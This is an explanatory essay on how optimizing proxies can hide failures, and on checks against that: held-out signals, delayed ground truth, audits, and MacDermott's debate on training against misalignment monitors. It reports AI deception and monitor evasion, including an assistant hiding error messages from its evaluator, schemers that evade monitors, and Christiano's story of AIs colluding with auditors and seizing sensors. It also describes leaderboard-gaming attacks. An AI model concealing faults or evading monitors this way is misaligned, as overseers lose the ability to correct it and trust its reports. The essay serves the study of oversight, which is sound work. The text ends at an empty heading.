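# Held-out measurements, delayed ground truth and audits as checks on optimizing a proxy

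## The claim that optimizing a measure hides what it misses

People who run companies, schools or AI training programs usually can't reward what they want directly, so they reward a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. The true target is what these overseers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Training, search and incentives select for high proxy scores, and the strength of that selection is called optimization pressure. Under enough pressure, the proxy can stop matching the true target, and some writers on AI risk argue that overseers can no longer tell when this happens.

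In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines a software executive who worries about bugs and starts paying developers for changes that lower the number of error messages on the manager's dashboard, and fining them for changes that raise it. Some bugs may get fixed, but the developers also stop writing code that reports errors, so the software fails silently. Customers have the same experience as before, and probably a worse one over time as more faults go undetected.

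Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the same scheme. In RLHF, a widely used way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, people pick the better of two answers from the model. Developers typically fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices, and then adjust the first model until its answers get high scores from the reward model. The proxy is how good an answer looks to the people judging it.

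Wentworth's argument starts from the usual engineering process of building something, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and repeating. Feedback training does remove failures that the judges notice, but people overlook some flaws systematically. An answer with such a flaw scores as well as a sound answer, or better if the flaw made it easier to look good, so training doesn't remove it. After enough rounds, the remaining failures are mostly ones the judges can't see, and the process fails because they can no longer see what goes wrong. This doesn't require a clever or scheming model, since selecting for high scores is enough to cause it even at low levels of capability. Wentworth expects well-intentioned AI companies to make this mistake by training until they stop seeing a problem and then believing they have fixed it.

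### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The general phenomenon is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors, as when a coach drafts basketball players on height alone (the example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019)).
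- Extremal: hard selection pushes into a range where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds, like a wind gauge in a storm beyond its design limits.
- Causal: acting on a feature that merely goes along with the target raises the proxy and leaves the target where it was. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) offers the case of a reward model that favors long answers because informative answers tend to be long.
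- Adversarial: someone with other goals exploits the choice of proxy, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones (Campbell's law, about the corruption of social statistics, belongs here).

The gaps between a proxy and its target differ a lot in how much damage they do, so knowing that a proxy misses something isn't enough to predict how bad the result of optimizing it will be. Suppose the proxy equals the true target plus independent noise, and the target and the noise both follow bell curves with the same spread. A candidate who scores 10 points above average on the proxy then has an expected true value 5 points above average. The score overstates the candidate's expected true value, but choosing the top scorer is still right, and selecting harder still brings gains. The results are worse when very large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's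 law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, including whether over-optimizing is merely useless or actively harmful.

### Invisible in one signal, or in all of them

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a close formal counterpart to Wentworth's office. An assistant installs software while a human evaluator sees only the log, and the assistant can redirect error messages to keep them out of the log. An evaluator who finds no message about a package can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely enough, RLHF produces an assistant that hides errors.

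The general result takes a few lines. Let J be the average true value of what an assistant does, and J_obs the average value as it appears to someone who sees only the observations. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate. Feedback training seeks the highest J_obs. Suppose the best-looking assistant isn't truly the best, and the truly best one isn't the best-looking. Compared with the truly best assistant, the best-looking one has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its gap is bigger. A bigger gap needs more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the extra overestimation deceptive inflation. Cutting underestimation at the expense of real value they call overjustification; their example is an assistant that prints long logs nobody wants, to prove to a distrustful evaluator that it did the work.

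The theorem concerns idealized training with unlimited comparisons, and the experiments use toy problems. Still, it makes precise something that is close to true by definition: a failure that survives strong optimization tends to be invisible in the signal that the process optimized. If it had lowered the score, training would have selected against it. (Only close to true, because optimizers are imperfect, and a visible fault can survive when removing it costs more score than it gains.)

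The algebra does not support the much stronger claim that the failure is invisible in every signal anyone could consult. Anyone who checks the computer itself, rather than the log, can see that the installation failed, and the executive's customers experience the crashes. Whether another measurement detects a failure depends on which measurements exist, who reads them, and how the optimization has affected them. This is an empirical question, and the answer can vary from case to case.

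Lang and colleagues show that more of the same feedback may never be enough to determine what the evaluator values. Even if the developers know exactly what the evaluator sees and believes, several accounts of the evaluator's values can fit the feedback equally well, and some of them favor an assistant that hides errors. When the researchers corrected for the evaluator's limited view, training found the truly best behavior in three of four test cases, one of them by what they consider luck. One remedy they mention is to mix a few expensive evaluations based on full observation with many cheap ones based on partial observation.

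Such channels come in roughly three kinds, and the executive could have used any of them. A held-out signal is a measurement that plays no part in producing or selecting the thing it measures, such as a count of refund requests that affects nobody's bonus. Keeping the count out of bonuses helps because a bad product is less likely to pass a test that nobody tuned it to pass. Delayed ground truth is evidence about the true target that arrives only after the product has been approved or put to use, such as customers leaving a year later. An independent audit is an examination by someone whose pay, job and access don't depend on the party examined. An outside engineer who reads the code and reports to the board might qualify if the executive can't fire her.

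Wentworth's *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* (2022) offers more support for such checks than his attack on RLHF might suggest. At a startup, he and his colleagues ran experiments to raise the rate at which visitors clicked through to sign up, and they took the results to show what users wanted to see. After noticing an oddity in the daily figures, he checked the server logs, which served as a held-out signal, and found that many of the biggest effects came from changes in how long people had to wait for a page. He admits in a footnote that his numbers are invented, though the story is true in outline. He concludes that a single yes-or-no experiment almost never measures what its designer thinks, but that measuring enough different things might reveal what is really going on.

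### A matter of degree

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the main objection to the 2022 essay in its comments. He called the argument structurally invalid because it sorts worlds into those where iterative design works and those where it fails. He wrote that feedback training fixes some problems and hides others, so its value is a matter of degree. He suggested a continuous scale of how well iteration works, with a threshold above which humanity survives. Better feedback techniques move the world up this scale until, at some point, they stop helping. Ngo left open whether the world would reach the threshold before then, but leaned towards yes if developers don't overuse the techniques.

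Wentworth replied that easily noticed problems will get fixed anyway, because customers complain, engineers file bugs, companies pay testers, and developers train away whatever turns up. He argued that extra research on RLHF would matter only if this ordinary iteration fell just short and a little more would succeed, and he considers the chance of that negligible. Ngo answered that there are intermediate worlds where RLHF works only because people researched it in advance, or where finding its failures early leads them to something better. Wentworth granted that he was making a substantive claim about probabilities, and said his real reason was that he puts the chance of iteration failing for human-level AI close to 1.

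Neither offers data on how wide the middle band is. But Wentworth's reply implicitly concedes that channels outside the original feedback catch problems, since he assumes that customers, bug reports and testers do. He also expects developers to train on what these channels catch, at which point a check starts to become part of the proxy.

Max Harms took up the dispute three years later in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He agreed that careful iteration towards a safely correctable AI would probably fail but doubted that anyone could know this in advance. His estimate of the chance of success was about 11%, which he got by multiplying rough guesses for three sources of disaster that he treated as independent. He compared the problem to judging whether a student understands algebra, where nobody can see understanding directly, but passing each harder exam, with the teacher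 out of the room and no cheating device in sight, is some evidence of it. Wentworth rejected this inference. He argued that when people use something easy to observe as evidence about something hard to observe, their picture of how the two relate is usually so wrong that they may as well flip a coin over which way to update. He allowed a large exception for fields with market feedback, where such evidence can work if enough consumers can recognize a problem.

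### How the claim could survive the checks

Where held-out signals, delayed ground truth and audits exist, the stronger claim holds only if these checks also fail. They can fail by missing what the proxy misses, by becoming part of what is optimized, or by producing results too late.

A shared blind spot is a failure that both the proxy and the check miss. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The design works in every test, and people share it online, but nobody thought to ask whether it converts easily into a bomb. Ten more tests of its power output wouldn't help, since none would check for that. Bringing in an expert may not help either. A medieval lord with two AI advisers, one warning that a strange powder will explode and the other explaining that it grants visions, lacks the background to tell which is right. Some goals also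 have no later outcome to check against. Trial and error can't settle whether a vote for a candidate helped bring about the society a voter wants, and Wentworth considers this the deepest of the difficulties.

A check is absorbed when it comes to be optimized itself, through direct training, repeated selection or incentives, which makes it weaker evidence about the true target. Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes this happening across a whole economy. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory's AI colludes with the auditors who value its output. People penalize the adviser once the fraud comes out, train on corrected audit figures, add cameras and satellites, and audit the auditors. These fixes work for a while, but each becomes part of what the machines optimize, until their only real goal is that no trouble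 is ever reported. They finally achieve it by seizing the sensors. The story shows that this path is coherent, not that it is likely, and Christiano says that alignment is harder in it than he expects. But *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, also warns that hardening measurements step by step can lead to AI systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically. If so, a clean record on a check that has shaped the system is weaker evidence than it appears.

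Wentworth's example of a harm discovered too late is leaded petrol. Lead made engines run more smoothly, but it also made people more stupid and aggressive. No laboratory trial of the fuel would have revealed this, because a test would have had to run for decades at large scale. In effect, the fuel was tested on the public. The harm wasn't invisible in every signal, but it became known too late to spare the people who had breathed the fumes.

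How useful a late result is depends on whether developers can try again. One commenter under the essay argued that the real problem is irreversible catastrophe, whether AI progress is sudden or gradual. Iteration presumably finds a solution eventually, if one exists, but not necessarily within a fixed number of rounds. If the irreversible step is twelve years away, a check that takes five years allows two corrections, while one that takes twenty years allows none, however accurate it is. A very sudden jump in AI capability leaves no time for corrections. A gradual rise leaves time for some, but the systems keep changing between rounds, so each correction addresses a problem that has already changed.

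## Testing a model with a check compared with training on it

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that testing a model with a check is different in kind from training on the check. A developer whose check exposes a bad model can throw the model away and start again, or keep training it until it passes. Either way the developer ends up with a model that passes. MacDermott's argument rests on a toy example, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) retells.

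Suppose a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model (one that does what its developers want), and only 10% of the ideas work. Among models trained using these ideas, 90% of the aligned ones pass the developer's test and 90% of the misaligned ones fail it. But a tiny adjustment can make a misaligned model that fails the test pass it without making the model aligned.

### Discarding the failures

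Suppose the developer keeps the test out of training, tries ideas at random and throws away every model that fails. Out of 100 runs, 10 produce an aligned model, and 9 of those models pass. The other 90 produce a misaligned model, and 9 of those also pass. So a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with 10% for an untested model. Since 18 of the 100 models pass, the developer needs about 5.6 runs on average to get one that passes.

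The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a pass should change our opinion of the model. Here the odds start at 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 10 = 9, so a pass raises the odds to 1 to 1. This calculation doesn't require a theory of how training works, because the test only sorts models the developer would have produced anyway and doesn't change their pass rates.

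### Training until the model passes

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Bayes' rule still applies, but with new pass rates, because training only has to change a misaligned model slightly to turn a fail into a pass. If nearly every misaligned model ends up passing, then passing is almost no evidence of alignment, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near the base rate of 10%.

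MacDermott presents this 10% as a judgment, since nobody can be sure how a penalty changes the course of training. His analogy is trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, using the translation of one sentence as the test. Asking strangers on a street corner works well, because the first person who can translate the sentence probably does speak French. Advertising the sentence and the prize on a poster works badly, because the first passer-by can get a chatbot to do the translation.

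He was arguing against the view that a developer who detects misalignment can only halt AI development or train against the detector. Starting again with a different idea is another option, but how much it helps depends on the numbers. In his own weak case, 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. The odds then go from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99, which leaves a 2% chance of alignment. (Real developers also use earlier scores to choose what to try next, and this repeated selection wears a test out.)

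### Two tests with the same blind spot

Several weak tests can together be as informative as a strong one if their errors are independent. In the weak case, passing seven independent tests would raise the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 56%. Adding a second test as strong as the one in the main example makes a large difference, but only if it catches misaligned models that passed the first.

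| Tests that a model must pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 50% | 5.6 |
| Two tests with independent errors | 90% | 11.1 |
| Two tests, where half the misaligned models that pass one also pass the other | 64% | 7.9 |
| Two tests that always fail together | 50% | 5.6 |

With independent errors, about 8 of the 10 aligned models in 100 runs pass both tests, and so does about 1 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the tests share all their errors, the second test passes exactly the same 9 misaligned models and the developer learns nothing from it. (The 64% row also assumes that the tests err independently on aligned models.)

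A developer can't easily find out which row applies. Misaligned models that pass both tests look just like aligned ones, so nobody can count them. Researchers could train a model against a single detector, then measure how much worse the other detectors become at catching the remaining misbehavior. This would roughly indicate the overlap, but only for kinds of misbehavior they already know how to recognize.

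### When training on the check pays

A published reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, accepts the arithmetic but not the rule that developers should keep misalignment detectors out of training. Training on a check changes two quantities: the odds that a run produces an aligned model at all, and the likelihood ratio of the test afterwards. The comparison between two ways of training, 1 and 2, is

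(odds after a pass under 1 ÷ odds after a pass under 2) = (likelihood ratio 1 ÷ likelihood ratio 2) × (base odds 1 ÷ base odds 2)

If the result is above 1, training method 1 is better for a developer who can wait for a pass. So training on a check is better if it raises the base odds by a larger factor than it lowers the likelihood ratio. Suppose it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40% and cuts the likelihood ratio from 9 to 3. The odds that a passing model is aligned are then 2 to 1, or 67%, compared with 50% without this training. If training makes the test uninformative, it has to raise the base rate from 10% to more than 50% to be better, which is demanding but not implausible.

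Training on a test that is easy to fool might still make a model better if the training happens early enough. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* gives the example of asking a model whether it is aligned. A weak model may not be able to lie well, much as children's behavior is often easier to read than adults'. A developer could therefore keep only weak models that pass, then build up their abilities with tasks that honest models find easier to learn from than dishonest ones. By the end, any model could fake the answer, so the question is useless as a test. But if values tend to persist once a model has them, more of the finished models will be aligned.

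Training on a poor proxy can also lower the base rate of aligned models. If the developer rewards models for reporting few mistakes, a mostly aligned model that reports a few honest mistakes may earn less reward than a misaligned one that never admits any.

The reply also disputes that a model's closeness to one that passes the test determines what training will do. The outcome depends on the rest of the training objective. If the rest already scores misaligned models that fail the test 10 units higher than misaligned models that pass, a reward of 1 unit for passing may change little. If it scores them equally, the same reward could turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment, as MacDermott fears. It's hard to know in advance which case holds, so his 10% is a reasonable default for a test that is easy to fool, but not a general result about training.

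### Paying for discarded runs

Discarding models is expensive. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* describes an organization that might discard several $10 billion training runs before it abandons the approach. At that price, MacDermott's procedure costs about $56 billion on average, and a second independent test doubles that cost. A developer who can afford only three runs has a 55% chance that all three will fail. If the organization will release something regardless, a test whose result it can't afford to act on is worth little, and the chance of getting an aligned model on the first attempt matters more, which favors training on the check. But this argument assumes the organization is impatient, and a developer who is willing to release nothing can still benefit from a failed test.

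A good check also has better uses than blind retrying. The developer can learn from discarded runs which ideas are bad and stop using them, or apply the check earlier, while the model is still too weak to fool it.

The 5.6 runs and the 50% both depend on the runs being independent, and *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* includes the objection that this is very unrealistic. The same community comes up with all the ideas, often with the same data and the same gaps in its understanding, so if one idea fails, the others are more likely to fail too. Each failed test should therefore lower the developer's estimate of the chance that the other ideas on the list will work.

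The number of discarded models is part of the evidence, and anyone who sees only the final pass will be too confident. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is fairly easy and half the ideas work, and an 80% chance that it is hard and none of them do. The average success rate is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first run still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps going until something passes will always get a pass eventually, even if alignment is hard and every pass is false, so the whole procedure has only an 18% chance of ending with an aligned model. If the first four models fail and the fifth passes, the chance that the fifth is aligned is just under 10%, about the same as for an untested model.

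### Aligned models and two kinds of schemer

A schemer is a model that pursues goals its developers don't want and hides this from them. Some schemers are detectable, meaning a monitor catches them at least some of the time, and others always evade it. Suppose a training run has a 50% chance of producing an aligned model, a 40% chance of a detectable schemer and a 10% chance of an undetectable one.

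If training against the monitor removes every detectable schemer and has no other effect, the aligned and undetectable shares keep their 5-to-1 ratio. The aligned share rises from 50% to 83.3%, and the undetectable share from 10% to 16.7%.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. If the developer would have released a detectable schemer, the total chance of releasing a schemer falls from 50% to 16.7%. But if the developer would have shelved any model that the monitor caught, the chance of releasing an undetectable schemer rises from 10% to 16.7%. Discarding caught models and retrying also gives 16.7% if the runs are independent, so the increase comes from insisting on a model that passes rather than from anything specific to training.

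Training can do better or worse than removing the schemers that the monitor catches. Before training, the odds of getting an aligned model rather than an undetectable schemer are 5 to 1. R is the factor by which training multiplies these odds.

- If R is 1, training acts as a plain filter and gives the 16.7% above.
- If R is below 1, training favors concealment. In the worst version of MacDermott's story every detectable schemer learns to evade the monitor, which leaves a 50% chance of an undetectable schemer (R is then 0.2).
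- If R is above 1, the lesson generalizes, and some runs that would have produced schemers produce aligned models instead.

A little generalization isn't enough to keep the undetectable share from rising, because the 40 points that belonged to detectable schemers have to go somewhere. The share stays at 10% or falls only if

R ≥ 1 + (share of detectable schemers ÷ share of aligned models)

With the numbers here, R has to be at least 1 + 40 ÷ 50 = 1.8, which raises the odds from 5:1 to 9:1. If detectable schemers made up 60% and aligned models 30%, R would have to be at least 3. So the more often separate training runs produce schemers that the monitor catches, the more cautious a developer should be about training against that monitor. More examples of bad behavior give training more to learn from, but they also give it more information about which behavior the monitor can detect. A hundred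 examples from one model are less worrying than a hundred from many separately trained models.

R could be above 1 if the examples are varied and the monitor is hard to game, for instance because it reads the model's internal activity. But nobody knows how to measure R well. A developer could train against some monitors and test with others, which works only if the monitors miss different things. Even then, the result might not carry over to situations none of the monitors covers.

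The formula leaves out some drawbacks and benefits of training against a monitor. Once a developer does this, the monitor is less useful for estimating how common hidden scheming is, and the developer has fewer caught schemers to show people who doubt the risk. But leaving a known fault in a model also has drawbacks. If a model often does deliberately poor work, with little harm each time, training on the caught examples may be reasonable, partly because researchers could then rely on the model more for safety work.

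### Which signals to train on and which to reserve

The dispute is mostly about two kinds of signal. One is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which a second model can monitor for signs of cheating. The other is the model's internal activity, which researchers can read with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognize something like deception. Experiments have found that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide misbehavior, depending on factors such as the monitor's accuracy and how far training lets the model move from its starting point. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports partly restoring the chain of thought's usefulness to monitors after other training had degraded it, but only in models built for such experiments.

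The case for training on more of these signals starts from the fact that all alignment training uses proxies. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that critics make an "isolated demand for rigor" when they accept training on a model's behavior but rule out training on its internals in principle. Some of what developers want may be easier to specify using internals, such as whether a model acted for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. He also points out that training tends to favor whatever is easiest to learn. A probe therefore has to be very robust if a model can do well on a task only by defeating it, but if the model can also do well honestly, defeating the probe only has to be harder than learning the honest way.

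*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* adds that proxy-based training has worked fairly well so far, since current language models are helpful and honest in most contexts, though they still oversell unfinished work and cheat on some tasks. Wentworth's objection applies here too, since this record would leave out whatever the proxies miss. The paper mainly proposes using several strong monitors that look at different things, so that the easiest ways to fool one are caught by another. Some concealed misbehavior might still get past all of them, but it could be so hard to learn that training produces honest behavior instead.

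The essay also prefers other responses to a plain penalty when a monitor catches misbehavior. A developer can fix the task that allowed it or leave the example out of training. The developer can also have a model describe what went wrong in general terms, extract a principle and train on that principle. This should encourage concealment less, because the principle covers hidden versions of the same fault as well as the visible one.

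People who want to reserve the signals for testing worry that training on them may teach a model to hide problems. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In a comment on Nanda's essay, the researcher Bronson Schoen denied that the demand for rigor is isolated, because his real requirement is a held-out detector. A developer who trains on behavior can still check the model's chain of thought, and then its internals. But if the developer trains on the internals and the bad behavior disappears, the obvious possibility is that the internals no longer reveal it, and the developer has no deeper level to check.

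Schoen also thinks that AI companies have the burden of proof backwards. He expects them to use any method that helps a product unless somebody has already shown that it causes concealment. His main evidence is how laboratories have handled reasoning traces. Nanda replied that "held-out detector" covers many tools. If training breaks a simple probe, a more complex probe or a probe for another concept might still work. He also doubts that interpretability is a reliable test yet, and says there are no lie detectors that he trusts. Keeping a signal out of training protects very little if the signal can't detect much. But Nanda's reply also means that nobody knows which tools would still work after training, which is why he wants the research.

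The two positions come closest on how to use a probe. Nanda is less worried about training against a frozen probe, which stays fixed throughout, because researchers can probably train a new one on the finished model as a check. He is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so. The model is then under pressure to become unreadable to any probe, which could ruin the whole family of tools. Another commenter questioned this, since a model that has escaped one simple probe may go on shifting in ways that a retrained probe can still follow. As with the two tests that fail together, a new probe is a useful check only if it doesn't share the blind spot of the one used in training.

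*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends holding some detectors back but suggests that, with enough variety, developers might be able to train on all of them. Commenters objected most strongly to the suggestion of training on all of them. One accepted that there is no deep reason to train on behavior and not on the chain of thought, but insisted that some test, and anything remotely similar to it, must stay out of training. Another pointed out that developers would need a held-out check to learn whether varied monitors produce good behavior rather than concealment. I think the reply's own formula supports that objection. Under the formula, training on a check is worthwhile when the base rate rises enough, and a developer who has trained on every check has no good way to measure the base rate.

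The essay's author answered that developers can also reason about which outcome a training setup favors, and that parents don't usually avoid teaching a child to behave well just to keep a test of the child's character. The author admitted that the analogy isn't clean. Parents also keep seeing the child in unplanned situations for years, so they have a held-out check whether or not they meant to keep one.

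## How a hidden test wears out when it is used repeatedly

MacDermott's calculation leaves out developers who use earlier scores to decide what to try next, as most do. If a change raises the score by luck, the developer keeps it and builds on it. Over many rounds, the model accumulates lucky gains that are specific to the hidden test items. Selection alone can therefore turn a held-out signal into an absorbed check, even though no model trains on those items.

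### The best of a hundred equal models

Suppose 100 models would each answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run, and a developer scores them all on the same 1,000 hidden questions. Each score has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so that model will appear to be about 83% accurate. It would still average 80% on 1,000 new questions, so the developer has overestimated its accuracy by about 3 points, although none of the other models would have been a better choice.

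Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a limit on this bias that covers any rule for choosing which result to report:

average bias ≤ σ × √(2I)

Here σ is the standard error of each score, and I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice of model and the random errors in the scores. The mutual information is zero if the errors did not affect the choice, and it grows as their influence on the choice increases.

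A developer who names the model before seeing any scores has I = 0 and no bias. Always choosing the top scorer of 100 equally good models gives I = ln 100, or about 4.6, which limits the bias to at most 3.8 points, slightly above the actual 3. Picking at random from the top ten lowers the limit to 2.7 points. If one model is much better than the rest, the bias is close to zero because that model scores highest on almost any set of questions. The number of models tested is therefore a poor predictor of bias, which can be larger with ten closely matched models than with a thousand models when one is far better than the others.

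### Questions that depend on earlier answers

If a developer settles on k models before seeing any scores, the scores stay fairly accurate even for large k. On a test with n questions, the chance that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n), so the margin of error grows only as √(log k ÷ n). With 1,000 questions, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 6.4 points of its true value for 100 models, or within 8.0 points for 10,000 models.

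This guarantee fails when later models depend on earlier scores. The error can then grow as fast as √(k ÷ n), and *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that achieves this without any skill at prediction. The setting is Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions where participants submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and then submits their majority vote on each item. Each kept set matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

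The table gives approximate scores for a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers, the number in Blum and Hardt's simulation.

| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% |

Quadrupling the number of submissions barely improves the best single guess but roughly doubles the majority vote's lead over chance on the leaderboard. On items outside the leaderboard, the majority vote is right only half the time. Only the final submission used earlier scores, so a single adaptive step can greatly inflate a leaderboard score.

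### Telling the developer less

The best-known defenses limit how much each answer reveals about the hidden items. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews the principle behind them: the less information earlier analyses release, the less bias they can cause in later ones.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes Thresholdout, an algorithm that answers the developer's questions so that the developer never has direct access to the hidden data.

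1. The developer submits a model, and the algorithm computes its score on the training data and on the hidden data.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, which the algorithm blurs with random noise, it returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
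4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise masks the effect of any single hidden item, so the developer can't fit a model to chance features of a few items. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of overfitted models the developer submits grows more slowly than the square of that size.

In an experiment, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 hidden records with 10,000 attributes each and labels that had nothing to do with the attributes. An imaginary analyst kept the 500 attributes that correlated best with the labels in the training data, as long as the hidden data confirmed the correlation, and combined them into a classifier. This sounds like careful practice, but the classifier scored over 63% on both the training and the hidden data, when its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 points,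 prevented the overfitting to the hidden data, though its answers could be off by up to 4 points. (These settings were looser than the proof requires.)

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It compares each new submission with the best score so far. If the submission is better by a set margin, the leaderboard displays its score, rounded. Otherwise the leaderboard displays the old best score again, and the participant learns only that the attempt didn't clear the margin. Random guessing reveals little, because each new record makes the next one harder to set, and only about log k of k guesses produce a new score to exploit. The worst-case error grows as the cube root of (log k ÷ n), compared with √(k ÷ n) for Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard.

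Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition with 200 teams, and the Ladder's rankings were very close to Kaggle's. This suggests that withholding small improvements does little harm to honest participants. The replay doesn't show how much the Ladder protects a real competition from overfitting, since this one had little of it.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

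### Scores fell, but rankings mostly held

The theory allows severe damage, so researchers looked for it in the most heavily reused tests. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new images for CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition test, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new images fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. They did the same for ImageNet, a much larger test, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), and accuracy fell by 11% to 14%.

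Repeated use of the test probably didn't cause this drop. If developers had been overfitting to the test for years, the most recent models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from. Those models lost less than the older ones. Each point of improvement on the old ImageNet test corresponded to more than a point on the new one, and the order of the models was almost exactly the same. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder and that the models couldn't cope with even small changes of this kind, a weakness the old test hadn't revealed.

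The researchers rebuilt the tests by copying the original procedure, so neither the old tests nor the new ones could reveal failures that the procedure doesn't check for.

Kaggle competitions offer a second kind of evidence, since participants see scores on a public set of items during the competition but are ranked at the end on a private set. According to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), a 2019 study by Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private results across more than 100 competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally move together, with considerable variance.

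There are exceptions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle physics competition with close to 2,000 participants in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. *MS MARCO* (2021), about a test of search engines, reports that the leader on 5,793 public queries would rank third or fourth on average on a private set. But the private set had only 45 queries, so chance alone could explain the drop.

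Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of selection by training 36,000 models. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer fixes before training. In each run the researchers trained 30 models with random hyperparameters, then picked one winner using a validation set, the accepted method, and another using the test set, which textbooks forbid. Picking on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a small language task. The ranking of model types didn't change on three of the five benchmarks, and a single neighboring pair swapped places on the other two.

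These effects are far smaller than the drops on the rebuilt tests, which supports the view that selection didn't cause most of those drops. However, the experiment covers one search by one team, not the accumulated choices of a field over a decade.

### Leaked items

A language model can also score too well because the test items were in its training data, which researchers call contamination. Hiding the items protects against this, but reporting fewer scores does not. Selection can still happen when the items are hidden, because it requires only the scores, and reporting fewer of them protects against it. Contamination can happen without bad intent, since people post test questions online and developers train on text from the web.

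*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) compared small models deliberately built to cheat with the leaders on HELM Lite, a public collection of language tests. The cheating models won on most of the tests. One scored 93.8% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, compared with 80.9% for the best genuine model on the leaderboard. Best-of-many selection could not plausibly give a small model so large a lead.

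New questions can reveal both problems but can't easily separate them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares scores on GSM8k, a popular set of arithmetic word problems, with scores on GSM1k, a newly written counterpart. Yi-6B-Chat had the largest gap, scoring 43.7% on GSM8k and 35.7% on GSM1k. This 8-point gap is about twice the inflation that picking the best of 100 equal models would produce on a 1,000-item test, so selection probably doesn't explain all of it. Leaked problems are an obvious possible cause, though the new problems could also be harder for the model.

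Even here the ranking hardly changed. Of eleven models in the comparison whose scores fell by 4 to 8 points, only one neighboring pair swapped places. A developer who wants to know which of these models is best at arithmetic would get almost the same answer from the old test, but a school that wants to know how often a model gets the arithmetic wrong would get too low an error rate.

### When only some developers get extra attempts

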